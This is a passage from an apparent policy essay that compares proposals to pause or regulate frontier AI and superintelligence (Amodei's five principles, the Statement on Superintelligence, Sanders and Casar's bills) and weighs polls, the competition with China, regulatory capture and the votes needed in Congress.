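Amodei's essay of 30 November sets out five principles for a law covering only companies at or near the frontier. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build its successors. The fifth, which is closer to the letter's standard, would let the authorities block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a certain level of ability without meeting matching safety and security standards, according to Mynavi News's summary. According to Diario TI, a qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei proposed no values for them.

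This goes well beyond Anthropic's earlier position. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposed letting the government block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. By November Amodei was willing to let the government stop their training too. The principle also has a sliding scale like the letter's, since a more capable model would need better safeguards.

The outline doesn't settle who has the burden of proof when the agency can't tell whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. An outline can leave this open, but a bill would have to resolve it, and companies would lobby hard over the wording.

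It is unclear which wording Anthropic would support. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI liked many of the essay's proposals. But according to Common Dreams, he pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now wants states to be free to go further than federal law, and has promised to make passing his principles one of his top priorities.

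Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, argued that deciding model by model can't work because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". This risk is serious if the agency has to approve or reject every model on thin evidence, but less so if it may refuse whenever the evidence is thin.

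### Who could keep a ban in place?

These proposals give the last word to very different people.

| Proposal | What has to happen before building resumes | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 letter | "We" are confident | Unspecified |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists broadly agree and the public strongly supports it | A sizeable minority of scientists, or a reluctant public |
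| Sobel's bill | Parliament passes a new Act | A majority of MPs |
| Sanders and Casar, ban on superintelligence | Congress changes the law | Either house of Congress, or usually the president |
| Sanders and Casar, pause on advanced AI | The new department has its staff and rules | Whoever controls its staffing and rules |
| Amodei's fifth principle | Safeguards match the model's abilities | The agency that sets and applies the thresholds |

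A scientific consensus differs from confidence because it depends on how many scientists agree. A regulator can be confident after weighing the evidence even if some scientists disagree. If "broad" meant 90% of the relevant researchers, just over 10% could keep the ban in place, for good reasons or bad ones. The statement doesn't specify the percentage or who counts as a relevant researcher. Many of the leading experts work for companies that want to build superintelligence, so counting them would give a different answer from leaving them out.

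A consensus that a system is safe also doesn't guarantee a low risk. Every scientist might agree that it was safe while privately putting the chance of disaster at 1%, which is far too high for a system that could kill everyone. The letter handles this better, at least in principle, because it requires more confidence when the stakes are higher.

Requiring public buy-in adds another veto that doesn't depend on evidence. Genetically modified food would have met the condition of scientific consensus but failed to win public support in most of the places Pew surveyed. Blocking it for that reason would have been a serious mistake. The case for a public veto is stronger for superintelligence, because nobody can opt out of the risk. The statement leaves open whether "the public" means one country or the whole world, and whether a poll, an election or a referendum would measure public support.

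### What the polls show

The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults shortly before it published the statement. The survey reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

With 2,000 people, the sampling error is only about two percentage points, so chance can't explain the result. The wording matters more, because the 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI after proof with people who would reject it even then. Only the first group agrees with the letter's standard. The sponsor was also campaigning for a ban, so more surveys like this one are needed, though that doesn't justify dismissing it.

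Wiblin cites similar figures in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. The first figure matches a 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 adults, which asked about keeping rules on safety and data security. Someone could support such rules and still oppose requiring developers to prove anything before they train a model.

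*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in an NBC exit poll for the November 2026 midterm elections, AI and data centres weighed heavily on more than half of voters' choice of candidates. The poll shows that people care about these issues, but a voter angry about a nearby data centre may have no view on superintelligence.

Polls like these can show that a strict rule would be popular, but not what people would accept as proof or whether anyone could supply it. Most people have never had to choose between a 1% risk of extinction and a ten-year delay to a cancer drug, and their answers might change if a pollster put the question that way. The public may also overestimate or underestimate the danger, so a popular rule isn't necessarily a wise one.

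### If China doesn't follow

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Trump has cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules. If American companies have to prove that their models are safe and Chinese companies don't, the Chinese companies may end up with the most advanced AI.

Amodei's answer is to slow China down as well. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, and protect American models from theft. This would preserve America's lead and give its developers time to be careful.

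He estimates that American models are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait halted all American progress and China kept going, two waits would use up a six-month lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because companies could keep using older AI to improve their models during the wait. The United States could therefore probably keep its lead through a modest delay, but not through a standard that held companies back for years, unless China accepted it too.

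Some restricted chips also get past export controls. Lau and colleagues note that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, has been accused of helping to supply them to China.

Miotti thinks the objection is a reason for an international ban. He proposes a coalition of countries that prohibit superintelligence at home and use sanctions, export controls and intelligence to stop anyone else from building it. He argued in Persuasion that inspectors could check compliance because the supply chain is narrow. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, one in the Netherlands makes the machines needed to produce them, and the largest data centres are visible by satellite. He adds that no country has an interest in a technology that could overpower its security forces.

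His argument about inspection is fairly strong for now, though he admits that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. His claim about national interests is weaker, because a government that expects to control a superintelligence may still want one. Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. That position would make an agreement difficult even if China were willing.

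The objection therefore counts heavily against a strict national rule that lasts for years, and much less against a short delay or a treaty with inspections.

### Rules that favour the leaders

Some startup founders suspect that big companies want regulation because it would keep out competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued that regulating frontier labs, which have "armies of lawyers," lets them write the rules and keep out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei discussed controlling AI at length without addressing how to control the officials who would have the power to stop it.

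Amodei's principles would exempt smaller companies, so a startup that makes videos would have nothing to file. It would need a safety case only if it tried to train a frontier model. By then it would be spending hundreds of millions of dollars on computation, and the safety case would add a fairly small share to that cost.

That answers the complaint about cost but not the one about influence. Anthropic and OpenAI know more than anyone about evaluating their own models, so officials will rely on their advice, and the resulting tests may suit their methods. A new company with an unusual but safer design could struggle to pass them. Regulators can reduce this risk by asking for safety cases instead of prescribing the tests. Independent evaluators and a right of appeal would help with Le Pogam's worry about officials.

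A ban on superintelligence favours incumbents less than licensing does. It restricts the companies closest to building superintelligence, while their competitors can keep catching up until they reach the same limit.

### What Congress could pass

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 votes needed to overcome a Senate filibuster. Trump could then veto it. To override him, supporters would need 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans even if every Democrat voted in favour. A bill as strict as the one from Sanders and Casar is very unlikely to get that many votes.

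Narrower measures have a better chance of passing. Wiblin suggests a law that would make companies protect their models from theft by the Chinese government before they trained more powerful ones. Members of both parties might support it. The law would apply the letter's standard only to the risk of theft, and a developer could produce fairly good evidence of its security by inviting experts to try to break in.
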